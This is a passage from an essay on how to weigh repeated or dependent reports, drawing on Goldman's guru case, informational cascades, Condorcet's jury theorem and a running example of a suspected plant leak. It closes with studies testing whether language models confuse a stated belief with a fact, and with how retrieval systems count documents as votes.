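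One good report can also outweigh several weaker ones in this calculation. Suppose the inspector's finding of no solvent has a probability of 0.18 if there was a leak and 0.9 if there wasn't, a ratio of 1/5. Adding it to the three independent reports takes the odds of a leak from 3 to 1 down to 3 to 5, or 37.5 percent. The plant probably did not leak, even though three of the four reports suggest that it did. The manager should still close the intake, because 37.5 percent is well above her threshold. With only the angler's story and the inspector's finding, the probability is about 6 percent and she should leave it open. But a system that counted ten copies of the angler's story as independent would put the odds of a leak at more than 1,300 to 1 even after including the inspector's finding, which would therefore make no practical difference.

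### Why a blind follower adds nothing

Goldman's paper concerns how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman objects to choosing the one whom more experts support, using the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, because their opinions always match his. If each accurate person's opinion deserved some weight, a guru with a thousand followers would be far more credible than a guru with none, even though the followers copied their opinions from him.

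To show what is wrong with this, Goldman splits the likelihood ratio for two concurring believers, X and Y, into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not-H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not-H)]

The first factor is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. A blind follower believes H whenever X does, so the second factor's numerator and denominator are both 1, and Y adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y repeats only 80 or 40 percent of what X says, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector." A newspaper that picks agency stories by length is a similar case.

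When Y agrees with X's report, the agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman describes two ways for this to happen. Y may have reached the belief independently of X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may have started from X's reasons, looked for objections that X had missed, and agreed only after answering them.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman argues that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice should not side with them for that reason alone, because Goldman assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders. His argument depends on this assumption about how the two groups form their beliefs, and the novice needs evidence for it.

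### Followers who choose or check

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007; not C. A. J. Coady) denied that the opinions of followers are always worthless. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, uses his example of several sensible people who believe a weather forecaster because they know how often the forecaster has been right. These people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting. When they repeat the forecast of a cold day, a newcomer learns something about the forecaster's reliability and so has more reason to expect the cold.

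Coady's point does less damage to Goldman's formula than it appears to. If the newcomer is unsure whether the forecaster is any good, a wrong forecast is more likely to have come from a bad one, and sensible people are less likely to repeat a bad forecaster. They are therefore more likely to agree when the forecast is right, so the second factor is above 1. The people Coady describes look like blind followers but are not. His point matters for news, because a newspaper's decision to subscribe to an agency may show that its editors think well of the agency. But a system that already has the agency's record learns little more from the fact that a tenth newspaper subscribes.

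Jennifer Lackey (2013) went further and argued that no good principle discounts opinions merely for being dependent. Barnett illustrates her argument with an exam in which Anna and Beth give opposite answers and Chad copies Beth's. If Chad went over Beth's reasoning before copying, his agreement is a second check on it. If he checked only that Beth was good at logic, his agreement is still evidence about Beth. If he would have copied her however bad she was, he is irrational, and Lackey thinks that his irrationality, rather than his dependence, explains why his answer adds no evidence.

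Barnett answers with a case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chick by its strut, and one woman judges it by head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the woman says "female," an onlooker should think the chick equally likely to be either. The millions had good reasons and didn't copy each other, but because they all used the same method, the first verdict determined the rest. Barnett concludes that the value of a second opinion depends on whether we could have predicted it from the first, and that it adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty.

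This account also covers the copier who vetted his source. If we did not know how Chad's assessment of Beth turned out, we learn from his agreement that it was favorable. If we already knew, we learn nothing more from his copying, and we would have had the same reason to trust Beth's answer if he had missed the exam. Similarly, an editor's reasons for trusting the angler are evidence that a system should count once, however many times the paper reprints the story.

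A newspaper that checks before it prints falls between a copier and an independent witness. Suppose a paper hears the angler's story and makes some calls. If the plant leaked, the paper runs the story with a probability of 0.8. If the plant did not leak, its calls lead the paper to drop half of the stories it would otherwise have run, so the probability is 0.4. The article has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which raises the odds of a leak from 3:9 to 6:9, a probability of 40 percent. A pure copy would have left the probability at 25 percent, and an independent report with the angler's ratio of 3 would have raised it to 50 percent.

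A second paper that makes its own calls may add as much evidence as the first, but it adds hardly any if it phones the same people and gets the same answers. A careful paper's decision not to print a story is also evidence. If the first paper investigated and decided not to print, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or 1/3, which exactly cancels the angler's report and returns the probability to 10 percent. A system that searches for articles about the leak will miss this evidence because the article was never published.

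Barnett's exam has the same pattern. If students are right five times in six, one answer warrants about 83 percent confidence, and two independent matching answers warrant about 96 percent. If Chad copies Beth but catches half of her mistakes and never changes a correct answer, their matching answers are right 10 times in 11, or about 91 percent of the time.

A second report can add evidence even when it shares a source with the first. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give the example of two friends who say that a storm is coming. Weather forecasts are right 80 percent of the time, and the friends can make mistakes in passing them on. If the odds of a storm start out even, the first friend's report raises the probability to 68 percent. The second friend's report raises it to 82 percent if the friends saw different forecasts, and to 76 percent if they saw the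 same one. Even with a shared forecast, the second report makes it more likely that the first friend read the forecast correctly. Similarly, if two reporters attend the same interview and both write that residents blame the plant, the system can be surer of what the residents said, but it learns much less about the leak. A reprint helps with neither, since it would repeat any misquotation.

When two sources tend to disagree, their agreement can be stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources. Barnett describes two contrarians, each right five times in six, who disagree as often as that accuracy allows. They are both right two thirds of the time and disagree the other third, so whatever they agree on is true. No sources in Harnwick fit this pattern exactly, but if the plant's union and its owners both say that a tank overflowed, their agreement deserves more weight than the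 same statement from two papers with one owner.

### How sensible people reach empty agreement

Agreement among careful people can also provide almost no evidence. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens in what they called an informational cascade. People decide one after another, and each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not what they knew. At some point the earlier choices outweigh anything a newcomer could know privately, and from then on everyone makes the same choice.

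Suppose residents at a public meeting in Harnwick take turns saying whether they think the plant leaked, and all start from even odds. Each has either smelled solvent or not, and this observation points to the right answer two times in three, a likelihood ratio of 2. If the evidence is evenly balanced, residents go by whether they smelled solvent themselves.

The first resident smelled solvent and says the plant leaked, and the second did too and says the same. The third smelled nothing. She can work out that the first two both smelled solvent, so she has two signs of a leak and one against. The odds are 2 × 2 × 1/2, or 2 to 1 in favor, so she reasonably says that the plant leaked. The fourth resident realizes that she would have said so whatever she had smelled, so he learns nothing from her report. He is in the same position she was in, and he and everyone after him will say that the plant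 leaked whether or not they smelled anything.

After fifty residents have spoken, a listener has fifty statements but independent evidence from only two people. The odds of a leak are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. If all fifty had written down what they smelled before the meeting and agreed, the odds would have exceeded a quadrillion to one. A meeting like this settles on the wrong answer one time in five and stays there. One person's sense of smell is wrong one time in three, so hearing fifty people speak in this way is only a modest improvement on hearing one.

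Cascades count against the idea that an opinion's value comes from the believer's independence of mind. The third resident weighed the earlier speakers' reliability and compared their conclusion with her own evidence, much as Lackey asks of a rational believer, yet her statement still has a likelihood ratio of 1. Goldman's test gives the right result here, because she would have agreed with the others whether they were right or wrong.

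Such agreement is also fragile. If the inspector announces that she found no solvent, her ratio of 1/5 brings the odds from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 5. Her single sample outweighs the unanimous opinion of fifty people, and the next speaker again has reason to rely on what he smelled himself. For the same reason, a reporter covering the meeting would do better to ask people what they smelled than what they think.

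According to Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, David Coady defends rumors by arguing that people are less likely to pass on a rumor they find implausible, so a rumor becomes more credible as it spreads, except in special circumstances. Alexandra objects that people find a story plausible when it fits what they already believe, which may be false. Sunstein (2008), in *'She Said What?' 'He Did That?' Believing False Rumors*, likewise says some false rumors succeed because they fit what a group already believes. If people in Harnwick have disliked the plant for years, they will readily pass on a rumor of a leak, whether or not it is true.

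The filter does work in some places. Alexandra cites research showing that workplace rumors tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. The subject matters to the people involved, several of them probably know something relevant, and everyone knows which colleagues are unreliable. A rumor about a broken valve might therefore deserve a good deal of weight if it circulates among the plant's night shift, but it deserves much less if it circulates on a national discussion site among strangers with no stake in the matter.

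### Two sources, or two newspapers

Journalists used a practical version of this view long before anyone applied it to software. Under the two-source rule, a reporter must confirm a claim with a second source before publishing it. Metales and colleagues note that the rule requires independent sources rather than separate publications. A reporter who finds the angler's story in two newspapers has not satisfied the rule. Two officials who attended the same briefing do not satisfy it either if they know only what they heard there.

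The rule is useful but rough. Two independent sources with ratios of 3 each bring the probability of a leak to only 50 percent, which is not enough to print that the plant leaked. Two with ratios of 10 each bring it to about 92 percent, as would a single source with a ratio of 100, such as a record of the discharge in the plant's own log. The rule makes sense for people who can't put numbers on their sources, provided they have already thrown out the weak ones.

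Studies of newspapers suggest that separate articles often share a source. Metales and colleagues cite research by Lewis and others (2008) on British national newspapers, which found that most articles relied wholly or mainly on news agency copy or public relations material. The journalist Nick Davies called this practice "churnalism." The earlier METER corpus project measured how British papers reuse stories from the Press Association, the national news agency, and found everything from verbatim reprints to heavy rewriting. Different wording therefore does not prove separate reporting. Two journalists can summarize the same press release in their own words without seeing each other's articles, but the company that issued it is still their only source.

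A good news agency may be more accurate than most of the papers that print its work. Its story deserves the weight that the agency's record supports, but it counts as one report no matter how many papers print it.

### When nobody knows who copied whom

All of these calculations assume that the system knows how the reports are related, and usually it doesn't. Pilditch and colleagues show that there is a problem even when it does. Their two friends now talk to a third, Danny, and only Danny talks to us. He says that a storm is coming. It should matter whether his friends saw one forecast or two, but the standard method for such problems, a Bayesian network (a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached), cannot calculate how much. To include Danny, we have to enter how likely he is to predict a storm after hearing what his friends said. If we enter the same probabilities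 in both cases, his report gets the same weight in both. To make the weights differ, we would have to enter the adjustment for shared sources that we wanted the network to calculate.

Journalists and summarizers are often in Danny's position. When an article says that "several people" reported a leak, the writer has already combined their accounts, perhaps badly, and readers cannot separate them. Pilditch and colleagues suggest passing on details as a modest remedy. If three neighbors each say that John saw a bear at ten on Tuesday night, the listener can tell that there was one sighting, but if they say only that someone saw a bear, there might have been three.

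Without such details, a system needs a starting assumption. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat experts' opinions as independent of one another and so simply count experts. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field often share influences, even when neither has influenced the other. Goldman's caution seems right for news, since so much of it comes from agencies and press offices. Presuming independence is also risky because anyone who can set up ten websites could get the system to raise its estimate of a claim's probability from 10 percent to near certainty.

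The system can at least check whether the reports' independence affects the decision by doing the calculation both ways. Suppose ten websites carry the angler's story and the system can't tell whether any of them did their own reporting. If all ten are copies, the probability of a leak is 25 percent, and if all are independent, it is over 99.9 percent. Both are above the water manager's threshold of 20 percent, so she should close the intake without waiting to find out. Once the inspector has reported, the figures are about 6 percent and still over 99.9 percent, so the right decision depends on where the stories came from. It is then worth opening the articles to look for a credit to the radio station.

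## The view that wide agreement is itself a guide to truth

Checking ten articles for a credited source takes time, and some don't name one. On the third view, a system that can't trace its reports to their source may still treat their agreement as a reason to believe them. People often do this. For example, someone who thinks the recycling truck comes tomorrow will put a bin out today after seeing one outside every other house on the block.

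### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem that supports this habit. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists two assumptions, that every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

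Suppose three voters are each right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

For n voters who are each right with probability p, the general formula adds up every case in which more than half are right:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

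Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With eleven voters the majority is right about 75 percent of the time, and with 101 voters about 98 percent.

The theorem does not require any voter to be an expert, or anyone to know which voters are better. This makes it attractive for a system whose only information about its sources is what they said.

The 75 percent is an average over close and lopsided votes. Each vote has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and votes on opposite sides cancel, so only the margin matters. Starting from even odds, a 6–5 vote makes the majority's answer 60 percent likely, the same as a single vote would, while an 11–0 vote puts the odds at about 86 to 1. A system that reports only which side won discards the margin and ignores the prior odds. If the odds of a leak at Harnwick start at 1 to 9, a 6–5 vote for a leak raises its probability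 to only 14 percent, so the majority is probably wrong.

### When common belief is evidence

Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, examines the old argument that God probably exists because most people believe so. He reaches no firm conclusion about God, but his account of when a common belief is evidence applies to many other questions. Other people's beliefs deserve weight partly because those people may have evidence that we lack. Their conclusions are also a check on our own reasoning, even if we have all the same evidence. John Stuart Mill thought that other people's opinions should carry little weight with a "thinker," who should look for the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that thinkers can misjudge those reasons, so it helps to know how others judged them.

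He imagines ten people who do the same calculation. Nine get the same answer, and the tenth, the most reliable, gets a different one. The tenth should usually defer to the others. Suppose she is right 95 percent of the time and the others only 80 percent. Even if only one wrong answer were possible, it would be nearly 14,000 times as likely that she was wrong as that all nine were.

Kelly accepts that people can create evidence for a claim just by believing it, odd as that may seem. If everyone in the group independently made the same mistake, each of them would have good reason to become more confident in the wrong answer after hearing from the others. Their agreement would be real but misleading evidence.

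Kelly's test is whether the truth of the claim is part of the best explanation of why people agree on it. If only one of nine people did the calculation and the others copied the answer, the copying explains the agreement and "the numbers drop out." Goldman's guru case led to the same conclusion. Agreement can also fail Kelly's test when nobody has copied. Suppose a man frames his butler so skillfully that everyone who sees the evidence reasonably concludes the butler is guilty. The man knows they agree because he planted the evidence, so he should give their agreement no weight.

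Kelly adds that a plausible rival explanation weakens the support that agreement gives a belief, even if no one has shown that the explanation is true. If most of Harnwick believes that the plant leaked, the reason might be a leak, the wire story, or years of dislike for the plant's owners. A system should take these alternatives into account even if it can't tell which is correct.

### What missing coverage shows

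If wide coverage is evidence that something happened, a lack of coverage can be evidence that it didn't. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg summed up this reasoning in the title of a chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). His later article *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022) uses the Eiffel Tower as an example. Anyone who has not heard that it collapsed can safely assume it is still standing.

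*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for relying on a source's silence. The source must exist, reliably cover matters of this kind, have had enough time to find out and report, and have reported nothing, and its reports must normally reach the person relying on it.

Suppose an unfamiliar website reports that the Harnwick plant exploded last night, and the system gives the report even odds of being true. By the next evening no other outlet has mentioned an explosion. The probability of that silence is perhaps 0.02 if the plant exploded and close to 1 if it didn't. The odds fall to 1 to 50, a probability of about 2 percent. Suppose instead that the website had reported a small leak. Other outlets might well miss that, so the probability of silence is 0.9 even if the report is true. The odds fall only to 9 to 10, a probability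 of about 47 percent.

Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend was sure he would have heard about it. The decline was real but had received little coverage. Goldberg thinks this reasoning is especially risky for local news, because many people still expect the coverage they had before so many local outlets closed.

In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) thinks that silence from news outlets is a good guide to the broad outlines of science that matter for public policy, but not to fine details or obscure topics. Levy imagines a video that corrects the estimated warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 2.5–4 degrees Celsius to 2.45–3.98. The lack of news coverage gives a viewer no reason to dismiss the correction, since no outlet would bother to report such a small change.

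For an AI system, Goldberg's last condition is often the weak one. The system's training data may end before the event, or its search tool may not cover the local paper. An empty search result counts against a leak only to the extent that the search would have found an article if there were one.

### Majority voting over documents

Following the majority is a sensible default for many questions. When many outlets report an election result, a storm or a football score, the report is usually right. If the majority answer is right for 98 out of 100 such questions, a system that traces every story to its origin will do 100 investigations to correct at most two answers.

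In software, this default can take the form of majority voting over retrieved documents. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a version in which a language model answers the question separately from each source's documents. A program then groups the answers that mean the same thing and picks the largest group:

chosen answer = the answer u with the largest Σᵢ 1(yᵢ = u)

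Here yᵢ is the answer from source i, and 1(yᵢ = u) equals 1 if that answer is u and 0 otherwise. Every source gets one vote, whatever its record. Hwang and colleagues' own method instead gives reliable sources more weight, and they note that plain majority voting works only when most of the retrieved documents are trustworthy. Models also tend to give the majority answer when no program counts the votes. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), four models agreed with most of the documents on 68 to 73 percent of questions.

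Voting requires each document to give an answer, but an attitude report may not give one. If the model reads the wire story's "Residents believe the plant leaked" as a yes (attribution loss), the ten reprints become ten votes, which it then treats as independent (overcounting). With the columnist's vote, the result is 11–1 for a leak.

Hwang and colleagues let the model answer "I don't know" when a source has no relevant information. Suppose the system also recorded "I don't know" for every article whose author doesn't vouch for an answer. The reprints would no longer count as votes, but neither would the article about the inspector, because its author only reports what she said. The columnist would win 1–0, and the system would have excluded the best evidence in the collection. To include it, the system would need to count the inspector as a nested source with her own vote.

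### When voters share their mistakes

Copying is the simplest way to break Condorcet's independence assumption. If one of eleven papers is right 60 percent of the time and five others copy it, those six always form a majority, so the majority is right only as often as that one paper.

Secret ballots and separate newsrooms prevent copying, but they don't make people's judgments independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters who never communicate may still see the same evidence, share the same assumptions or work in the same distracting noise. When one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

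Suppose that the shared evidence is good for two questions in three, and each voter is then right 80 percent of the time. For the third question it is misleading, and each voter is right only 20 percent of the time. Overall, each voter is still right 60 percent of the time. For eleven voters, the majority is right with a probability of 0.988 when the evidence is good and 0.012 when it is misleading:

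2/3 × 0.988 + 1/3 × 0.012 ≈ 0.663

The gain over a single voter drops from about 15 percentage points to 6. Adding more voters hardly helps, because a very large group will almost always be right about the first kind of question and wrong about the second.

| Voters | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Shared evidence, each right 60% on average | Independent, each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
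| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 66.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 97.9% | 66.7% | 2.1% |

When voters are wrong more often than right, as in the last column, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and a larger group is more likely to choose the wrong answer.

These two problems are connected. In the shared-evidence example, the votes are independent once we know whether the evidence is good or misleading, but if it is misleading, the voters are no longer competent. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions. We can still make the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better as long as voters are competent more often than not. This gives some support for following a majority, but none for treating a huge majority as infallible.

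### What makes rumors spread

Voters have to answer the question they are asked, but people may share a story because it is surprising or makes them angry. The number of shares therefore need not reflect anyone's judgment that the story is true.

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets by about 3 million people on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. The chains were about claims that fact-checkers had investigated. False claims were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the original poster's number of followers. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Removing automated accounts did not change the main findings.

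To find out why, the researchers compared rumors with what a sample of users had seen on Twitter in the previous 60 days. False rumors were more novel. Replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. The researchers did not claim to have shown that novelty causes retweets. But in *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*, Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021) also found that emotional wording helps explain why true and false rumors spread differently. In *Misinformation exploits motivations to share outrage online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) found that people were more willing to share misinformation without reading it if it provoked outrage.

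Among claims doubtful enough to attract fact-checkers, a large number of retweets may be a mild sign that a claim is false. This is no reason to doubt most widely reported events, such as election results and football scores, because fact-checkers rarely investigate them. To test whether the fact-checkers' choices had skewed their results, Vosoughi and colleagues had students check over 13,000 other retweet chains that no fact-checking organization had covered. The pattern was nearly the same.

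Counting separate posts gave a different result from counting retweets. A larger share of true rumors than of false ones had more than 1,000 separate starting posts. A system that must use volume should therefore count the people who posted a claim themselves rather than those who passed on someone else's post. Even this is a rough guide, since a thousand people can read the same article and each write a post about it.

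The pattern of sharing may add little evidence about whether a story is true beyond the number of shares. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) found that true and false news seem to spread in similar ways and differ mainly in how infectious they are.

### When the number of reports is informative

The number of reports is most useful as evidence for public events with many witnesses. If the Harnwick plant caught fire at noon, thousands of people would see the smoke from different streets. People who could see the plant would also quickly deny a false report. A real fire would therefore be by far the best explanation for hundreds of reports that the plant was burning.

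Wide agreement is a much less useful guide to the truth about private acts. If someone opened a valve at night, perhaps three people know. A thousand posts about the valve can contain only what those three revealed and what everyone else guessed.

Technical causes are also difficult, because anyone can see dead fish but few people can tell whether solvent or farm spray killed them. If residents always blame the plant but the farm is usually responsible, they will be wrong most of the time, and their agreement will make the error look more credible.

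One incident can include both kinds of claim. After the earthquake in Japan on March 11, 2011, gas tanks exploded near the city of Urayasu, and a rumor spread on Twitter that chemically contaminated rain would fall. According to *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake*, the first clear correction appeared 90 minutes after the first rumor tweet, but the rumor kept growing much faster than the corrections. It died down only after the city said, about 21 hours after the rumor began, that it had no scientific basis. A system that judged claims by counting tweets that evening would have accepted the false rumor along with the true report of the explosion.

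Breaking news is unreliable partly because false claims take longer to settle than true ones. *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* examined 330 rumor threads and found that most true rumors were confirmed within 2 hours, but false ones tended to take about 14 hours to debunk. A rumor that is still unconfirmed after half a day therefore deserves less trust than it did at first, even if many more people are repeating it. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that notes written by users of X, formerly Twitter, reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average, but might come too late for the early stage when posts spread fastest.

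### Where the three views part

For the twelve Harnwick articles, the three views lead to different answers. A system that only records claims would list what the residents, the columnist and the inspector said. One that weighs evidence could use the earlier likelihood ratios, 4 for the wire story and 1/5 for the inspector, and estimate the probability of a leak at about 8 percent. One that counts every article as a vote would report a leak, by 11 votes to 1.

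The first disagreement is over whether the system should give a verdict. Even a system that gives no verdict must distinguish what people believe from what happened, so it matters whether language models can do this, especially when a belief is false.

The second and third views differ on what another report adds when nobody knows where it came from. If models already treat repetition as confirmation, they will follow the third view by default, whatever their developers intended. The harm depends partly on what people ask. A news product that mostly answers questions about elections and storms can rely on majorities more safely than one used to find out who caused a spill. The harm also depends on whether an agent keeps attributions when it writes a note that another agent acts on.

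Tracing sources is worth the effort for a decision about a town's water, but perhaps not for a football score. If instructions, better filtering or training could make a model keep track of sources easily, there would be less reason to rely on counting reports. To find out whether these methods work, developers need tests in which the majority is sometimes wrong, because a system that only counts reports will pass any test in which the majority is always right.

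## Whether models grasp the difference between believed and true

When a language model confuses what someone believes with what is true, the likely explanation is either that it cannot tell the two apart or that it can but answered the wrong question, checking whether a claim is true when the user asked who believes it. A clearer instruction could fix the second problem, known as task confusion, but not the first.

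### How KaBLE tests belief

Much of the evidence comes from KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation), a test set that Suzgun and colleagues built and ran on 24 models. As Dolan explains in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025), they started with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects. Half were facts from sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the researchers made the other half false by changing key details. They put each sentence into 13 types of question, for 13,000 in all.

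In one type of question, the user says, "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," and then asks whether he believes it. The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. Yes is always correct, because the user has just stated his belief. The fact that knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis doesn't change the answer. Other types attribute the belief to "James" or "Mary," or ask whether the claim itself is true.

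OpenAI's GPT-4o confirmed that users held a belief 98.2 percent of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4 percent of the time when it was false. For DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, the rate was over 90 percent for true beliefs and 14.4 percent for false ones. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives separate averages for models released before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, and for GPT-4o and later models.

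| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, the user's own | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop from true to false beliefs, another person's | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models were more accurate on facts and had almost stopped making the error about James and Mary, but they were hardly better at identifying the user's own false beliefs. They identified these 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for other people's false beliefs. A model that could not represent false beliefs should fail on both. The gap suggests that models tend to correct a falsehood when the user states it. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that training for accuracy and helpfulness causes this tendency.

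Zou, the study's senior author, leans toward the view that the models lack an ability. He said in an interview with Stanford University that models lack a complete or consistent mental model of the person they are talking to. That could explain why they do better on questions about James than on questions about the user. But answering the question about the user takes very little knowledge of the user, since the answer is in the sentence just before it.

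Two other KaBLE results give Zou's view some support. Changing "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe" in the user's question reduced the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs from 94.2 to 63.6 percent. In ordinary English, though, "Do I really believe that?" often invites second thoughts, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable. Models were also inconsistent about chains such as "James knows that Mary knows" something. They sometimes relied on the rule that whatever a person knows must be true and sometimes dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant.

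### The reverse of attribution loss

The KaBLE error is the reverse of attribution loss, in which a model treats what someone believes as fact. A model making the KaBLE error denies that a user holds a belief because the belief is false. If further tests proved that nothing had leaked at Harnwick, such a model might tell a resident that he doesn't think the plant leaked, just after he said he thought it had.

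A model can make one of these errors without the other. KaBLE uses claims that models can usually check against what they learned in training. News summaries contain many claims that models can't check this way, such as whether a plant leaked on Monday, so the model has no known fact to override the belief with. News articles also mostly report other people's beliefs, which newer models handle well on KaBLE. A poor score on the user's own false beliefs is therefore a bigger concern for a tutor or medical assistant than for a news summarizer. However, a summarizer may still drop an article's attributions even if the model scores well.

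Earlier researchers tested the other direction by asking whether a sentence such as "X said that p" implies p. According to Jhang, a 2019 study by Ross and Pavlick used 1,500 sentence pairs and 137 verbs, and found that both people and BERT, an early language model, tended to take the embedded claim as true. Basmov and colleagues later found that putting a claim under a non-factive verb, such as "believe", which doesn't imply that the claim is true, disrupted larger models' judgments of what follows from a sentence. Since people also tend to read "said that p" as a sign that p is true, some apparent attribution loss may reflect how people normally read such sentences.

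Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, measured how easily different wordings persuade a model of something false. They replaced the correct answer in each of 3,462 facts with a wrong one, worded each false claim in 19 ways, and tested 18 open-weight models. A model counted as persuaded only if it rejected the original fact and accepted the false claim. Reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least persuasive wordings, as were sentences with "might." Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were among the most persuasive.

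These models therefore gave less weight to a reported belief than to many other wordings, and more weight to a named authority. That is roughly what they should do on the second view, since an almanac is a better source on capitals than somebody's brother. But they were also unusually easy to persuade in the tone people use with small children, which has no bearing on whether a claim is true. They seem to respond to differences in wording whether or not those differences provide any evidence.

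### Eighteen ways to state a belief

KaBLE's first-person questions use the verb "believe." In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) replaced it with 17 other expressions, including "suppose," "was told" and "seriously doubt." They tested all 18 on ten downloadable models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, asking questions such as "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" The correct answer was again always yes.

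With "believe," models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain," but −14 for "seriously doubt," where the models did better on false claims.

The reversal for "doubt" is good evidence of task confusion. Suppose a user says he seriously doubts a false claim and asks whether he doubts it. A model that checks the facts will find his doubt justified and tend to answer yes, which is correct. If the claim is true, the same model will find the doubt mistaken and tend to answer no, which is wrong. Fact-checking should therefore make models less accurate on false claims for "believe" and on true claims for "doubt," as happened. If models instead had a general difficulty with false claims, they would do worse on them for both verbs.

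The 50-point figure is less convincing because "remember" is usually factive. Many English speakers would hesitate to say that somebody remembers something that never happened, so some of the "no" answers are defensible. This reasoning does not apply to "am certain," since people are often certain of things that are false.

The models' accuracy also depended on how confident the user claimed to be. When the user said he was 0 to 80 percent confident, the five largest models were right at least 73 percent of the time, and usually more than 90 percent. When he said he was 100 percent confident, their accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points on false claims but changed by less than 5 points on true ones. Since a sentence about 100 percent confidence is no harder to understand than one about 80 percent, a plausible explanation is that the models are more inclined to correct a falsehood when it is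 stated without qualification.

### What happens when fact-checking is forbidden

The models' written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In one case, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. When asked whether the user supposed this, Gemma 3 12B began by misdescribing the question: "The question asks if the statement within it is true." It then correctly pointed out that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, and answered no.

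Nguyen and Salim had another language model sort 9,000 such pieces of reasoning by their main strategy. In a hand-labeled sample, the model's labels for the fact-checking category closely matched the researchers'. About 43 percent of the responses checked the facts. On false claims, those responses were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the rest.

Hard questions might cause both fact-checking and mistakes, so this difference does not prove that one causes the other. Nguyen and Salim therefore added an instruction to the questions. In one version, they told the model that "your job is not fact checking" but answering the question about the user's stated belief. In a second, they told it to check the facts before answering that question, and in a third, they let it choose whether to check. The table gives average accuracy, and its first row covers "believe," "think,"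 "suppose" and "am certain."

| Expression | True claims, no instruction | True claims, checking forbidden | False claims, no instruction | False claims, checking required | False claims, checking optional | False claims, checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four positive belief expressions | 86.2% | 94.5% | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 83.2% | 89.1% | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
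| "Am 80% confident" | 79.0% | 90.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 54.4% | 78.1% | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

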